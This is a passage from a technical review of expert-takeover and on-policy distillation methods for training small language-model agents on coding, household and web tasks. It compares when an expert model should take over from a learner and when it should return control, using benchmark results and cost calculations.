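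With blocks of one step, the measured advantage of the expert was close to zero or even negative. Longer blocks made the advantage easier to see, but a fixed number of steps contains fewer of them. If d(k) is the expert's average advantage in a block divided by the random variation between blocks, then N steps contain N/k blocks and give a combined signal of

d(k) · √(N/k).

This signal was strongest for blocks of about 75 to 300 steps. Affinita and colleagues used 100 steps for most tasks and 30 for simple grid worlds. On the continuous control tasks, their method typically needed 2.55 times fewer steps to reach a good score than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that had no expert. The block lengths don't carry over to language models, where one turn can contain a whole search or test run. The signal also measures how well a block reveals which policy is better, not how much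 the learner gains from imitating it. Still, a coding agent whose training data end with the expert's first search has the same underlying problem.

Prices make single-turn takeovers even less favorable. Suppose a developer has a budget of about 450,000 units for takeovers that start at turn 20. Token counts are the same as before, and the expert would need until turn 40 to finish.

| Takeover length | Takeovers | Expert turns |
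|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 20 | 20 |
| 5 turns | 10 | 50 |
| 21 turns, to the end | 3 | 63 |

Lengthening the takeover from one turn to five halves the learner mistakes in the data but yields two and a half times as many expert turns. Lengthening it from five turns to 21 adds only 13 expert turns and leaves three mistakes. Most of the additional turns also start from states that the learner is unlikely to reach by itself, and some may come from an expert that is struggling.

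The best intermediate length depends on the length of the history. With a history of 2,000 tokens, a single turn costs 4,500 and a turn in a five-turn takeover costs 3,980, so single turns are only slightly more expensive. They may still not be worthwhile. In ALFWorld, single turns left the learner no better than before, even though they carried no extra charge for reading the history, because the expert ran on the researchers' own machines and only the tokens it wrote were counted.

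## Letting the expert finish, or alternating turn by turn

A developer can avoid choosing a takeover length in two ways. In the running example, the expert that takes over at turn 20 could keep control until it submits a patch. Or the developer could choose at random who acts before every turn, so that learner and expert alternate throughout the task. Lauffer and colleagues tested the first pattern on coding agents, and Li and colleagues tested both. Their main benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real issues from open-source projects. An agent solves a task if its patch passes the project's tests.

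### Handing over once

In Lauffer and colleagues' method, the expert takes over at a random step from 0 to 30 and finishes the task. The learner then trains only on the expert's turns from rollouts that pass the unit tests.

Their larger learner started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it on 2,000 demonstrations by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and held back another 3,000 of the expert's demonstrations for comparison. Their smaller learner has 7 billion parameters and trained on all 5,000 demonstrations. To save money, they used a different expert for it, an open 32-billion-parameter model that had learned from the same demonstrations.

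The larger learner and its expert made one pass through 2,308 tasks that the learner had not trained on. After a takeover, the expert solved 62.3% of them, while the learner alone solved 36%. All these tasks came from the expert's own demonstrations, so a model could solve them from a clean start. Some of the expert's failures are probably bad luck, since it may fail on a second try at a task it solved once. Others presumably happened because the learner's mistakes were hard to recover from.

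Because the unit-test filter discards these failures, a success rate of 62.3% means the developer must generate an average of 1.6 expert continuations to get one that passes. On another 2,476 tasks, which were harder, only 12% of rollouts passed.

| Training added to the 32B learner | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 demonstrations | 34.4% |
| 3,000 demonstrations | 36.0% |
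| 961 takeovers and 961 demonstrations | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0% |
| Takeovers without masking | 31.8% |
| Takeovers without the repetition filter | 36.4% |

Including the first 2,000 demonstrations, the best learner trained on 4,961 trajectories, and the learner given 3,000 more demonstrations trained on 5,000. With nearly the same amount of data, replacing about a fifth of the demonstrations with takeovers raised the score by four points, or 20 tasks. Two independent scores near 40% on 500 tasks can differ by about six points by chance, so this gap isn't conclusive. The learner trained on the smaller mixture also did better, solving 23 more tasks than the one trained on 2,000 demonstrations.

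Scores depend on the test setup. SWE-smith-LM-32B, an outside model trained on about 5,000 demonstrations, scored 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues ran it, but its developers report 40.2%. The takeover-trained learner leads only when both models run in the same setup, which is the fairer comparison.

The smaller learner also improved more with takeovers than with demonstrations. Lauffer and colleagues report a 14% relative advantage on SWE-bench Verified, where their best 7B learner scored 20.8%, so the absolute difference is under three points. They found early on that the 7B learner's training had to include some of the original Claude demonstrations, so they added 1,000 to every dataset.

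### Bad turns in successful rollouts

Without masking, training also treats the learner's turns before the switch as examples to imitate. For the 32B learner, this removed almost all the benefit of training: it scored 31.8%, compared with 31.2% before training. That is 8.2 points lower than with masking, a difference too large to attribute to chance. All of these rollouts ended in a working patch, but the tests check only the patch, and the learner's turns may have included mistakes that the expert then had to fix.

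The 7B learner scored 17% on SWE-bench Lite, another set of tasks from the same benchmark family, with or without masking. Training on the learner's own successful rollouts produced a similar split, with little effect on the 7B learner and severe damage to the 32B one. This is possibly because the 7B learner's expert was also a fairly weak model, so its turns were not much better than the learner's.

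Masking does not remove all the bad turns, because an expert can continue a learner's bad habits. In the rollout that Lauffer and colleagues print in full, the task was to fix yamllint, a configuration-file checker that failed when its ignore patterns came as a list. The learner repeatedly read three source files in chunks, including the file with the bug. After the switch, the expert spent its first two turns reading the next two chunks. It identified the cause on its third turn, then spent many of its nearly 30 remaining turns correcting its own test script. A two-turn takeover here would have taught the learner only to keep reading.

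The researchers therefore added a second filter, which removes a rollout if an agent takes the same action three times in a row or reads files at least 20 times in a row. The yamllint rollout comes from the training data even though it has more than 20 consecutive reads before the switch, so the filter may apply to only part of a rollout, perhaps the expert's part.

In the 32B setting, the filter removed 45 rollouts (3.6% of the total), and leaving them in lowered the score from 40.0% to 36.4%. In the 7B setting, it removed 260 (8.5%), and leaving them in lowered the SWE-bench Lite score from 17% to 11%, below the 13.3% the learner had scored before training on takeovers. A few rollouts with long loops can dominate the training updates because they contain many nearly identical actions. All the removed rollouts had passed the unit tests, since some training tasks are easy enough that an agent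 can waste 20 turns and still solve them.

The failure analysis gives little sign that takeovers taught the learner to escape from loops, although they should be good at this. OpenAI's GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each failed run and assigned it a cause. Among runs that ended without a patch, loops accounted for 58.0% before the extra training, 50.0% after 3,000 more demonstrations and 53.7% after the best mixture. Among failed runs that did submit a patch, the share in which the agent had not followed the instructions changed more clearly, falling from 40.8% to 24.2% after the best mixture, but demonstrations alone lowered it to 22.8%.

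### How far the learner drifts

Lauffer and colleagues also measured covariate shift directly. They ran the expert and two learners trained only on demonstrations on 10 tasks, with 50 rollouts per model. A separate embedding model turned the history at each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that similar histories have similar numbers. For each turn, the researchers fitted a normal distribution to the learner's histories and another to the expert's, then computed the Fréchet distance between them. In its usual squared form, this is

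d² = ‖μ_L − μ_E‖² + tr(Σ_L + Σ_E − 2(Σ_L Σ_E)^½),

where μ_L and μ_E are the average histories of the learner and the expert, Σ_L and Σ_E describe how the histories vary around those averages, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, then kept rising more slowly. Each fit used only 10 histories, far too few to describe variation in 4,096 dimensions, so the absolute values mean little. But when the researchers compared two halves of the expert's rollouts with each other, the distance stayed very low, so small samples can't explain the rise. The rise could still partly reflect harmless differences in writing style. Because the measurement covers only learners trained on demonstrations, it doesn't show whether takeovers reduce the drift.

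If takeovers are useful because the learner has drifted, later ones should teach more. To test this, the researchers sorted takeovers by switch step and trained the 32B learner on 372 from each range, together with 372 demonstrations. The learners solved 31% of SWE-bench Verified with switches at steps 0 to 6, 32.4% at steps 7 to 15 and 32.6% at steps 16 to 30. The scores rise with later switches, as predicted, but the highest and lowest differ by only eight tasks. All three are also close to the learner's 31.2% before training, so these datasets may have been too small to show much about timing.

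A selection effect could also explain part of the advantage of late switches, if that advantage is real. Lauffer and colleagues discard rollouts that end before the switch, so the late group contains only tasks on which the learner ran for at least 16 turns. These tasks are probably longer or harder than average.

### A new draw at every turn

Li and colleagues' main method closely follows the original DAgger. A random draw before each turn decides whether the expert or the learner acts, and the expert labels every turn, including the learner's. The one difference is that each round trains the learner only on the new batch of rollouts.

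The learners are Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the expert is Qwen3-Coder-30B, a larger model specialized in programming. Training lasts five rounds of 512 tasks each. The expert takes every turn in round one, 80% of turns in round two and 60% in each of the last three, for an average of 72% across the five rounds.

Li and colleagues compare this with their AggreVaTe-style variant, in which the learner acts for a random number of turns, up to 40, and the expert then finishes the episode. The learner's part tends to get longer as training proceeds. Unlike Lauffer and colleagues, they also have the expert label the learner's turns. The two variants use the same models, labels and number of rounds, but differ in when the learner and the expert act.

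The scores below cover 100 tasks held out from SWE-Gym, the training collection, and the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that ran in the researchers' setup.

| Training | 4B, held-out | 4B, Verified | 8B, held-out | 8B, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 8.0% | 11.6% | 4.0% | 8.2% |
| Successful demonstrations | 15.0% | 22.9% | 12.0% | 23.4% |
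| On-policy distillation | 16.0% | 23.4% | 16.0% | 26.2% |
| Expert finishes | 16.0% | 24.5% | 17.0% | 27.3% |
| Alternating turns | 17.0% | 27.3% | 19.0% | 29.8% |

Alternating turn by turn scored highest in every column. On SWE-bench Verified, the 4B learner trained this way solved 13 more tasks than the one trained by letting the expert finish, and the 8B learner solved 12 more. Chance alone could produce a gap of five or six percentage points between two scores of this size, so neither result is decisive, though both favor alternating.

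Some baselines are fairer comparisons than others. Reinforcement learning used only 293 tasks, while the other methods drew on 2,338. The demonstration-trained learners had just 684 trajectories, because the expert's patch had to pass the tests, while the takeover methods collected up to 2,560 rollouts and required only a valid submission. On-policy distillation is the closest match to the takeover methods, with the same number of rollouts, filter and training settings. Alternating beat it on SWE-bench Verified by 3.9 points at 4B and 3.6 points at 8B.

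A second experiment with the 4B learner gave each method the same number of training samples and tested on only 100 tasks from each benchmark. After about 3,000 samples, alternating had reached 20% on the SWE-bench Verified subset, against 13% for on-policy distillation. Li and colleagues attribute this early lead to the cold-start problem a learner faces when it works alone. With more data, alternating rose to 26%, while training on demonstrations peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%.

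### Why alternating might help

The success of alternating is surprising if the point of takeovers is to show recoveries from the learner's worst mistakes, because the expert interrupts those mistakes almost immediately. When the expert takes 60% of turns, the chance that the learner acts for the next 12 turns in a row is 0.4¹², or about 1 in 60,000, so the coding agent's twelve turns in the wrong file would almost never occur. But with a single switch at a randomly chosen step between 0 and 30, the learner acts until turn 20 or later about a third of the time.

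Alternating spreads the learner's turns over the whole task. The learner may pick a file at turn 5, edit it at turn 22 and misread a test result at turn 35, and the expert labels all three states. If the expert instead finishes the task, the data omit any mistakes the learner would have made after the switch, such as in editing and testing. Frequent help also keeps a weak learner's rollouts productive. Before training, the 4B learner submitted a patch in only about half of its runs, and a long stretch of its unaided work gives the expert a poor starting point.

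Li and colleagues checked whether the trained learners had become more like the expert in the states they reached on their own. They let the 4B learner work alone on 100 tasks and computed the average reverse KL between its token probabilities and the expert's. Training on demonstrations first lowered the reverse KL from 0.27 to 0.10, but it rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With either takeover pattern, it stayed near 0.10, roughly 20% below that later value. With on-policy distillation, it was still near 0.126 after 3,000 samples, even though that method trains the learner to minimize reverse KL.

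Covariate shift predicts the rebound, since more training on the expert's states made the learner less like the expert in the learner's own states. But the KL was about the same for both takeover patterns, so the KL doesn't explain why alternating solved more tasks.

In the failure analysis, another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, assigned a main cause to each failure. Among the 4B learner's failed patches, 15.7% changed the wrong file when the expert had finished the training rollouts, compared with 19.7% after alternating and 23.8% after demonstrations. Long expert continuations may better show how to find the right file because they contain a whole search. Alternating led to the smallest share of syntax and runtime errors, at 15.9% of failed patches, compared with 17.9% when the expert finished and 20.3% after demonstrations.

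After alternating, the 4B learner failed to submit a patch in only 2.1% of cases, or about 10 of 466. The vast majority of its failures were patches that didn't work. Li and colleagues also conclude that context length is the main remaining obstacle, because 57.5% of the runs without a patch had overflowed the context, but that percentage covers very few runs.

### Phasing out the expert

Li and colleagues never reduce the expert's share below 60%, so their learner doesn't practice working alone during training. Guided-OPD, the method in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, also alternates turn by turn but phases the expert out completely. The paper tests it on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and the online shopping simulation WebShop, but not on coding.

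The researchers began with a problem in ordinary on-policy distillation. They measured the expert's perplexity on the learner's text,

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p_E(token)),

where n is the number of tokens and p_E is the probability the expert gives each one. A perplexity of 5 means that the expert is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Perplexity rose from turn to turn, and at step 200 of training it was only slightly lower than at step 100. The researchers conclude that the expert's feedback gets less reliable as the learner drifts into unfamiliar states. High perplexity can also mean that the expert is right to reject what the learner wrote, though, and the measure can't tell these cases apart.

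In Guided-OPD, the expert's share of turns starts at 100% and falls to zero over the first 80% of training. With x as the fraction of this period that has passed, the share is

β = (1 + cos πx) / 2.

It falls slowly at first, to 85% after a quarter of the period, then to 50% at the midpoint and 15% after three quarters. The learner then completes the last 50 of its 250 training steps without help.

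The table shows success rates averaged over the three environments. The expert, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, scored 27.7%. In the one-shot handover, the expert writes the rest of a response once the two models' predictions differ too much.

| Learner | On-policy distillation | One-shot handover | Guided-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 11.3% | 13.0% | 15.0% |
| 1.7B | 16.1% | 15.5% | 19.9% |
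| 4B | 21.1% | 19.2% | 25.4% |

The one-shot handover helped only the smallest learner. The researchers think this is because the expert always writes the end in training, but the learner has to write it in testing. The one-shot handover differs in several ways from the takeovers of Lauffer and colleagues, who hand over between turns and mask the learner's part, so it is only weak evidence against letting the expert finish a coding task.

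An experiment with the 1.7B learner is more informative about persistent help because it kept the expert's share constant at 25%, 50% or 75% instead of phasing it out.

| Expert's share of turns | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (on-policy distillation) | 32.3 | 16.1% |
| 25% throughout | 34.4 | 16.1% |
| 50% throughout | 35.2 | 15.6% |
| 75% throughout | 35.9 | 14.8% |
| 100% falling to zero, cosine | 37.9 | 19.9% |
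| 100% falling to zero, linear | 36.1 | 17.0% |

In ScienceWorld and WebShop, the average score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, while the success rate counts only complete solutions. More constant help from the expert raised the average score but lowered the success rate. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* attributes this to the learner picking up many of the expert's intermediate steps but rarely having to practice recovering without a hint.

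Phasing the expert out avoided this trade-off, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. A linear decline gives as much total expert help as the cosine curve, yet its success rate was less than one point above plain on-policy distillation's. Either the method is hard to tune because small changes in the schedule matter this much, or some of the difference is chance. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* criticizes fixed schedules in general because they don't account for how much the two models currently disagree.

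Guided-OPD's results suggest that Li and colleagues might gain from lowering the expert's share further. This may not hold for their learners, which imitate the expert's labels even on turns they take themselves, and software repair also takes longer than household chores. Li and colleagues did not compare schedules.

### Tests, coverage and cost

Unit tests filter better if the expert finishes, since a patch from alternating turns reflects both models' work. The tests also can't check the labels for the learner's turns, because the environment never executed those labels. They make up about 40% of all labels in Li and colleagues' last three rounds.

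A strict filter would also waste a lot of data in their setting. The expert attempted each of 2,338 tasks once and produced 684 successful demonstrations, a pass rate of only 29%. If that rate held in alternating rollouts, the filter would discard more than two-thirds of the labels, including many good ones from rollouts that failed for some other reason.

Alternating needs more expert calls than letting the expert finish, but it can cost less per training example. Suppose the prices and token counts are the same as for the short takeovers, with a history of 20,000 tokens at turn 20 and a task that ends at turn 40. An expert that takes over at turn 20 and finishes the task makes 21 calls, which cost 151,500 units, or about 7,200 per example. An expert that labels all 40 turns reads the history as it grows, as in a full demonstration, so it also costs 218,000 units, or 5,450 per example. If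 the developer discards failed takeovers and the expert succeeds 62.3% of the time, finishing costs about 11,600 units per example kept.

These figures depend on the provider keeping the history in its cache between calls. An expert that finishes the task makes its calls in quick succession, but one that alternates with the learner has to wait for the learner's turns and any slow tests they trigger, and the cache may expire in the meantime. The comparison also counts all examples as equally useful, but many labels in alternating rollouts come from the early turns of a task or follow mostly expert actions, so they may add little beyond what ordinary demonstrations provide.

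Lauffer and colleagues point out that letting the expert finish also makes training more efficient, because each transcript needs only one pass, without the special packing that Li and colleagues use. A developer can keep this advantage and spend less on the expert by stopping after a few turns, but then loses the test result.

### Small learners and the frontier

All the learners in these experiments are small or old by current standards. The best solves 40.0% of SWE-bench Verified, and the best 8B learner solves 29.8%. According to R&D World (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had reached 95.0% and 95.5% by June 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. The 55-point gap is only a rough measure, because OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) found that some of the tests are flawed and that tasks have leaked into leading models' training data.

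Newer small models also outperform these learners. *SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with Qwen3.5-9B, which solves 57.9% of SWE-bench Verified before further training. On-policy distillation from a 27-billion-parameter expert, without takeovers, raises this to 61.7%. Training on the expert's own rollouts lowers it to 54.8%, though the researchers kept failed rollouts and expect that filtering them out would recover part of the loss.

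A learner that already solves more than half of its tasks needs rescuing less often and has less of a cold-start problem, which was one of the main arguments for letting the expert act early in training. The gains reported by Lauffer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues may therefore not carry over to such a learner. The Guided-OPD results are consistent with this, since success rate improved by a relative 33% for the smallest learner and 20% for the largest.

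Stronger learners also make methods that use less computing more competitive. In one variant, He and colleagues collect rollouts once from the initial learner and store the expert's token probabilities before training begins. This used 59% to 73% less computing time than collecting new rollouts throughout training, and the learners still improved. A takeover recipe for a current 9-billion-parameter model would have to beat this method, which doesn't require the expert to act in the environment.

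## Deciding when to take over and when to return control

Random timing wastes expert turns on moments when the learner was doing fine, and a fixed length may end a takeover too soon or too late. *UOPD* proves an identity that shows what a better rule should look for. Suppose the expert replaces single turns and the learner always resumes. With J now standing for expected reward instead of cost,

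J(assisted) − J(learner) = E[ Σ_t I_t · (Q(h_t, a_expert) − Q(h_t, a_learner)) ],

where I_t is 1 if the expert takes turn t and 0 otherwise. Q(h, a) is the expected reward after action a if the learner chooses every later action, whereas the recovery cost u assumes that the expert does. In the coding example, opening the right file is worth little if the learner can't fix the bug. It is also worth little if the learner would have opened that file on its next turn anyway.

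Q is unknown during a rollout. Some rules estimate it roughly from the two models' probabilities, while others let the learner continue and use the outcome.

### Disagreement as the chance of a takeover

In STI-OPD, the method in *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation*, the learner drafts each turn and the expert scores the draft before the environment executes anything. If r is the expert's probability for a token divided by the learner's, that token's score is r − 1 − log r, and s is the average over the draft. The expert then replaces the whole draft with probability

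s / (1 + s).

A score of 0.25 gives a 20% chance of a takeover, and a score of 1 gives 50%. The learner drafts the next turn as usual, so a takeover lasts one turn unless the next draw also selects the expert.

On tokens sampled from the learner, r − 1 averages zero and −log r averages the reverse KL, so their sum, the score, is an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL. The score is never negative, and it varies less than −log r alone when the two models assign similar probabilities.

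Averaging over a whole draft can hide a serious error. Suppose the two models give the same probability to every token of a 100-token draft except one in a file name, where the expert's probability is 1/100 of the learner's. That token scores 3.6, so s is 0.036 and the chance of a takeover is only 3.5%. If the expert's probability for one token is instead 100 times the learner's, s is 0.94 and the chance is 49%, even though the learner wrote a token that the expert favors. This second case is rare, because the learner must have sampled a token to which it gave a probability of 1% or less.

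A rollout printed in the paper shows that the score tracks mistakes only loosely. The task was to cool an apple and put it in a microwave. The learner correctly cooled the apple, and that action scored 0.993. It then tried five times to use a microwave it had not walked to, and those turns scored between 0.478 and 0.835. The expert had a 32% to 46% chance of stepping in each time, but the random draw did not select it until the sixth turn.

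### Correcting for words the learner didn't write

On-policy distillation estimates reverse KL by averaging log(π/p_E) over the learner's tokens, where π is the learner's probability and p_E the expert's. During a takeover the expert writes the tokens, and the same average becomes

Σ_x p_E(x) · log( π(x) / p_E(x) ) = −KL(p_E‖π).

Minimizing this would push the learner away from the expert. STI-OPD therefore multiplies each term by an importance weight, w(x) = π(x)/p_E(x), which cancels the expert's sampling probability:

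Σ_x p_E(x) · w(x) · log( π(x) / p_E(x) ) = Σ_x π(x) · log( π(x) / p_E(x) ) = KL(π‖p_E).

The expert must give some probability to everything the learner might write.

In the earlier KL example, the expert is equally likely to search or rerun the test, while the learner searches 99% of the time. The log ratio is 0.68 for a search and −3.91 for a rerun, so the unweighted average is −1.61. With weights of 1.98 for a search and 0.02 for a rerun, the average is 0.64, which is the correct reverse KL. But this gives almost no weight to the rerun, the action this learner most needs to learn. An STI-OPD takeover probably helps more by changing what happens next than by giving the learner an action to copy.

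The weight corrects for how each token was chosen given the text before it, but not for the expert having written that text or for the histories that follow from the expert's action. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all earlier expert tokens. If each of 200 tokens had a ratio of 0.9, the product would be below one in a billion, and the turn would have almost no effect on training. The weight also doesn't correct for how drafts are selected. The rule tends to discard the drafts the expert likes least, and because discarded drafts never enter training, the learner gets no penalty for them. The program clips the weights to keep training stable, so even the token-level correction is approximate.

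With a 4-billion-parameter expert and a 1.7-billion-parameter learner, STI-OPD reached 27.5% on ScienceWorld, compared with 17.1% for on-policy distillation and 26.1% for the expert. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, STI-OPD scored 39.7% and on-policy distillation scored 33.9%. Removing the importance weights lowered the ScienceWorld result to 21.5%, and using forward KL lowered it to 23.1%. Forward KL also reduced the learner's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 71.3 before training to 65.7, while the weighted version raised it to 74.3.

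The evidence on timing is less direct. Replacing the random draw with a fixed threshold on s gave at most 23.2% on ScienceWorld. When all methods had the same number of takeovers, STI-OPD scored 24.2% and Guided-OPD, which uses a preset schedule, scored 13.1%. But these two methods also learn differently from expert turns, and the paper doesn't test STI-OPD's training formula with the same number of takeovers at random turns.

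### Low expert confidence

*UOPD* does include a test with random takeover timing. The method itself scores each of the learner's drafts by the average log probability that the expert gives its tokens. It uses recent scores to set a threshold that a chosen share of drafts will fall below, much as some robots limit their requests for human help. For the 3-billion-parameter learner, this share falls from 30% to 5% during training. When a draft scores below the threshold, the expert replaces it with one turn of its own, which the learner imitates, and the learner then resumes.

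With a 30% quota, the expert replaces about three drafts in ten even if all ten are sound. A draft can also have low probability because there are many good options. If ten cupboards are equally worth opening, the expert gives each a probability of 10%, and swapping one for another gains nothing.

Before training anything, the researchers tested single expert turns on 93 ALFWorld tasks. They replayed the learner's rollout up to a chosen turn, let the expert take that turn and then returned control to the learner. The learner solved 13 tasks alone, 15 with one expert turn at a random point, and 24 with one at the first low-confidence point. The number of rollouts that revisited an earlier state fell from 87 to 85 with the random takeover and to 75 with the low-confidence one.

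The pattern held after training. On ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar layouts, the 3B learner succeeded 88.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for on-policy distillation and 83.8% when the same share of takeovers came at random turns. On WebShop, the success rates were 69.3%, 66.9% and 64.6%, in the same order. Badly timed takeovers therefore appear to be worse than none, although the five-point gap on ALFWorld between the 3B learner's result and the result with random takeovers is only about seven tasks. Too much help also hurt, as WebShop success dropped to 59.4% when the expert's share started at 50% and fell only as far as 30%.

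Low confidence wasn't clearly the best signal. A variant that used the gap between the two models' log probabilities did almost as well as UOPD on ALFWorld, and its WebShop success rate was within 0.3 points of UOPD's. However, its partial-credit score on WebShop was no better than with random timing.

### Waiting for evidence to build up

One odd turn is weak evidence that the learner is lost. *DASH-OPD* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore accumulates disagreement over several turns. It measures disagreement only on action tokens, so that a long stretch of reasoning doesn't dilute the disagreement over a wrong file name.

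After each learner turn, the program computes the average log(π/p_E) and standardizes it: it subtracts the average of the learner's earlier turns in the same rollout and divides by their standard deviation. If the result is z, the evidence of drift becomes

D ← max(D + z, 0).

The expert takes over once D exceeds a tenth of the turn limit, or 3 in a 30-turn task. If z is 1.2, 0.9, −0.5 and 1.6 on four successive turns, D is 1.2, 2.1, 1.6 and then 3.2, so the expert takes the next turn. The expert also takes over if the learner repeats an action or gets the same observation three turns in a row.

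During expert turns, evidence of recovery grows when the learner assigns the expert's actions a higher probability than it assigned the expert's earlier ones. Control returns to the learner once this evidence passes a separate threshold, which is 1 for a 30-turn task, and the expert has taken at least two turns. Engineers call this use of different conditions for taking over and returning control hysteresis. Thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every minute.

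Both signals can mislead. Each turn is compared only with the same rollout, so a learner that is lost from the start may never look worse than usual. A learner may also find the expert's last action unsurprising but be unable to choose the next one. After control returned in ALFWorld, the 1.7B learner went five turns without another takeover, or finished the task sooner, in 54% of cases, and the 4B learner did so in 73%. On WebShop, the figures were only 31% and 41%.

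Takeovers lasted 4.09 turns on average with the smaller learner and 3.61 with the larger one, and about half ended at the two-turn minimum. Before each takeover, the smaller learner had acted for an average of 4.43 turns and the larger one for 5.10. Setting K to 4 would be close to the average, but not to the individual takeovers.

In ALFWorld, the 1.7B learner solved 32.9% of tasks with DASH-OPD, compared with 29.2% for the best rival method. Never returning control lowered its score to 27.7%, and acting on single-turn signals lowered it to 28.8%. The 4B learner solved 41.2% with DASH-OPD, compared with 37.6% for the best rival. Each lead is ten tasks out of 274, from a single training run and one attempt per task, so chance could explain either. DASH-OPD led on every measure of task performance for both learners, but several of those measures overlap.

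### Checking what the learner does next

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Look Ahead Before You Distill*, measured how often a turn with high disagreement is worth replacing. They took 1,000 failed rollouts from ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, had the expert replace one turn in each, and let the learner finish. Replacing the turn with the most disagreement improved 30.9% of the rollouts, while replacing a random turn improved 5.7%. But among the 500 rollouts with partial-credit scores, replacing the high-disagreement turn made 19% of them worse.

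Their method, FutureBridge-OPD, tries to filter out the harmful replacements:

1. After a rollout, the program finds the learner turn with the most disagreement.
2. It replays the rollout up to that turn, and the expert takes the turn instead.
3. The learner continues for three turns.
4. The program compares these three turns with the three that originally followed. It keeps the expert's turn for training only if the new continuation has a larger share of tokens that the expert considers more likely than the learner does.

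The last step rewards similarity to the expert rather than progress on the task. It also uses only one sample of each continuation, so many close cases are decided by chance.

FutureBridge-OPD adds this procedure to a curriculum in which the learner starts partway through a successful demonstration and takes over at earlier points in the demonstration as training proceeds. With a 32B expert and a 1.7B learner, it solved 40.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 35.0% for the curriculum alone and 21.5% for on-policy distillation. On ScienceWorld it scored 6.8%, almost the same as the curriculum's 6.7%.

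Another experiment tested the method's parts separately, using a 4B learner and an 8B expert trained by reinforcement learning. The full method reached 74.1% on ALFWorld, compared with 71.9% without the check on the learner's continuation. With a randomly chosen turn it reached 62.3%, below the curriculum's 68.6%. Choosing the right turn clearly mattered more than the check, whose benefit is uncertain because results with and without it varied by three to six points between training runs.

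### Returning control as soon as the learner can finish

*VH-GPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses takeovers in reinforcement learning with GRPO and tests directly for success. The expert acts only if all eight attempts at a task fail with the same reward, because GRPO then has no better attempt to reinforce.

The program picks a failed attempt and restores a late state from it. If the expert can't complete the task from there, the program tries earlier states. Once the expert succeeds, the program lets the learner try to finish from several points on the expert's path. It looks for the earliest tested point from which the learner succeeds, then requires the learner to succeed from there again. A learner that finishes from a given state 20% of the time would pass both tests only 4% of the time.

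Training then uses the expert's turns up to that point and the learner's own successful ending. It also teaches the learner to prefer the expert's action to its own at the first turn where they differ.

The 1.5B learner trained with VH-GPO solved 94.8% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 59.4% for plain GRPO. That gap overstates the expert's contribution, because GraphGPO, which assigns credit to individual steps and uses no expert, reached 92.7%. On WebShop, VH-GPO led GraphGPO by 1.8 points, well within the variation between runs.

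The tests of when to return control are more informative. Returning it at a later point, chosen at random from those where the learner had succeeded, lowered the ALFWorld score by 4.7 points. Letting the expert finish the episode lowered it by 7.8 points, but this also removed the learner's own endings from training. In another test, removing those endings alone lowered the score by 4.2 points, so the longer takeover may account for only about half of the 7.8-point loss.

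The expert had 1.5 billion parameters even when the learner had 7 billion. Since the environment confirms each recovery, an expert that often fails can still be useful. The method needs states that a program can restore and an automatic check of success. It can also miss an earlier return point that it didn't test.

### A monitor for phone agents

Disagreement is a poor sign of error when a task has many correct solutions. On a phone, an agent can open a setting through a menu or by searching for it, and two competent models may choose differently. *OpenMobile* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a monitor that checks whether the learner is making progress. When the monitor detects a deviation, Gemini 3.1 Pro takes over and corrects it. Training masks the learner's steps.

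This approach works with experts whose token probabilities are unavailable. But a monitor can react only after the learner has visibly strayed, and it may flag an unusual but valid route as an error.

The data cover about 2,800 tasks in 20 Android apps. After training on them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 51.7% of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld and Qwen3-VL-8B solved 64.7%. Earlier models trained on public data had reached about 30%. Cheng and colleagues also generated tasks in a new way and used a very strong expert, so these scores don't show how much the monitor contributed.

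### Which comparisons to trust

Rankings of complete methods are unreliable because each paper's own method comes out ahead and the order of the others varies between papers. *STI-OPD* reports that FutureBridge-OPD was the strongest competitor on most tests. In *UOPD*, the same method beat plain on-policy distillation by 1.3 points on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks with a 3B learner and lost to it by 1.2 points with a 1.5B learner. Experiments that change one part of a method are more reliable evidence.

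| Method | Change to the rule | Test | Full method | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STI-OPD | Best fixed threshold instead of a random draw | ScienceWorld | 27.5% | 23.2% |
| UOPD | Random turns | ALFWorld, unfamiliar layouts | 88.8% | 83.8% |
| DASH-OPD, 1.7B learner | No accumulation over turns | ALFWorld | 32.9% | 28.8% |
| FutureBridge-OPD | Random turn | ALFWorld | 74.1% | 62.3% |
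| FutureBridge-OPD | No check on the continuation | ALFWorld | 74.1% | 71.9% |
| VH-GPO | Random later return | ALFWorld | 94.8% | 90.1% |

### Is early help better?

The evidence on timing seems to conflict. On Relay-OPD's mathematics problems, delaying the expert's takeover reduced the share of correct solutions from 42% to 29%. For Lauffer and colleagues' coding agents, switching at steps 16 to 30 gave slightly better results than switching at steps 0 to 6.

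The kind of task could explain this. A wrong step in a mathematical argument stays in the text and throws off every later step, including the expert's. A coding agent that reads the wrong file has wasted some turns but hasn't damaged the code, so delaying help does less harm.

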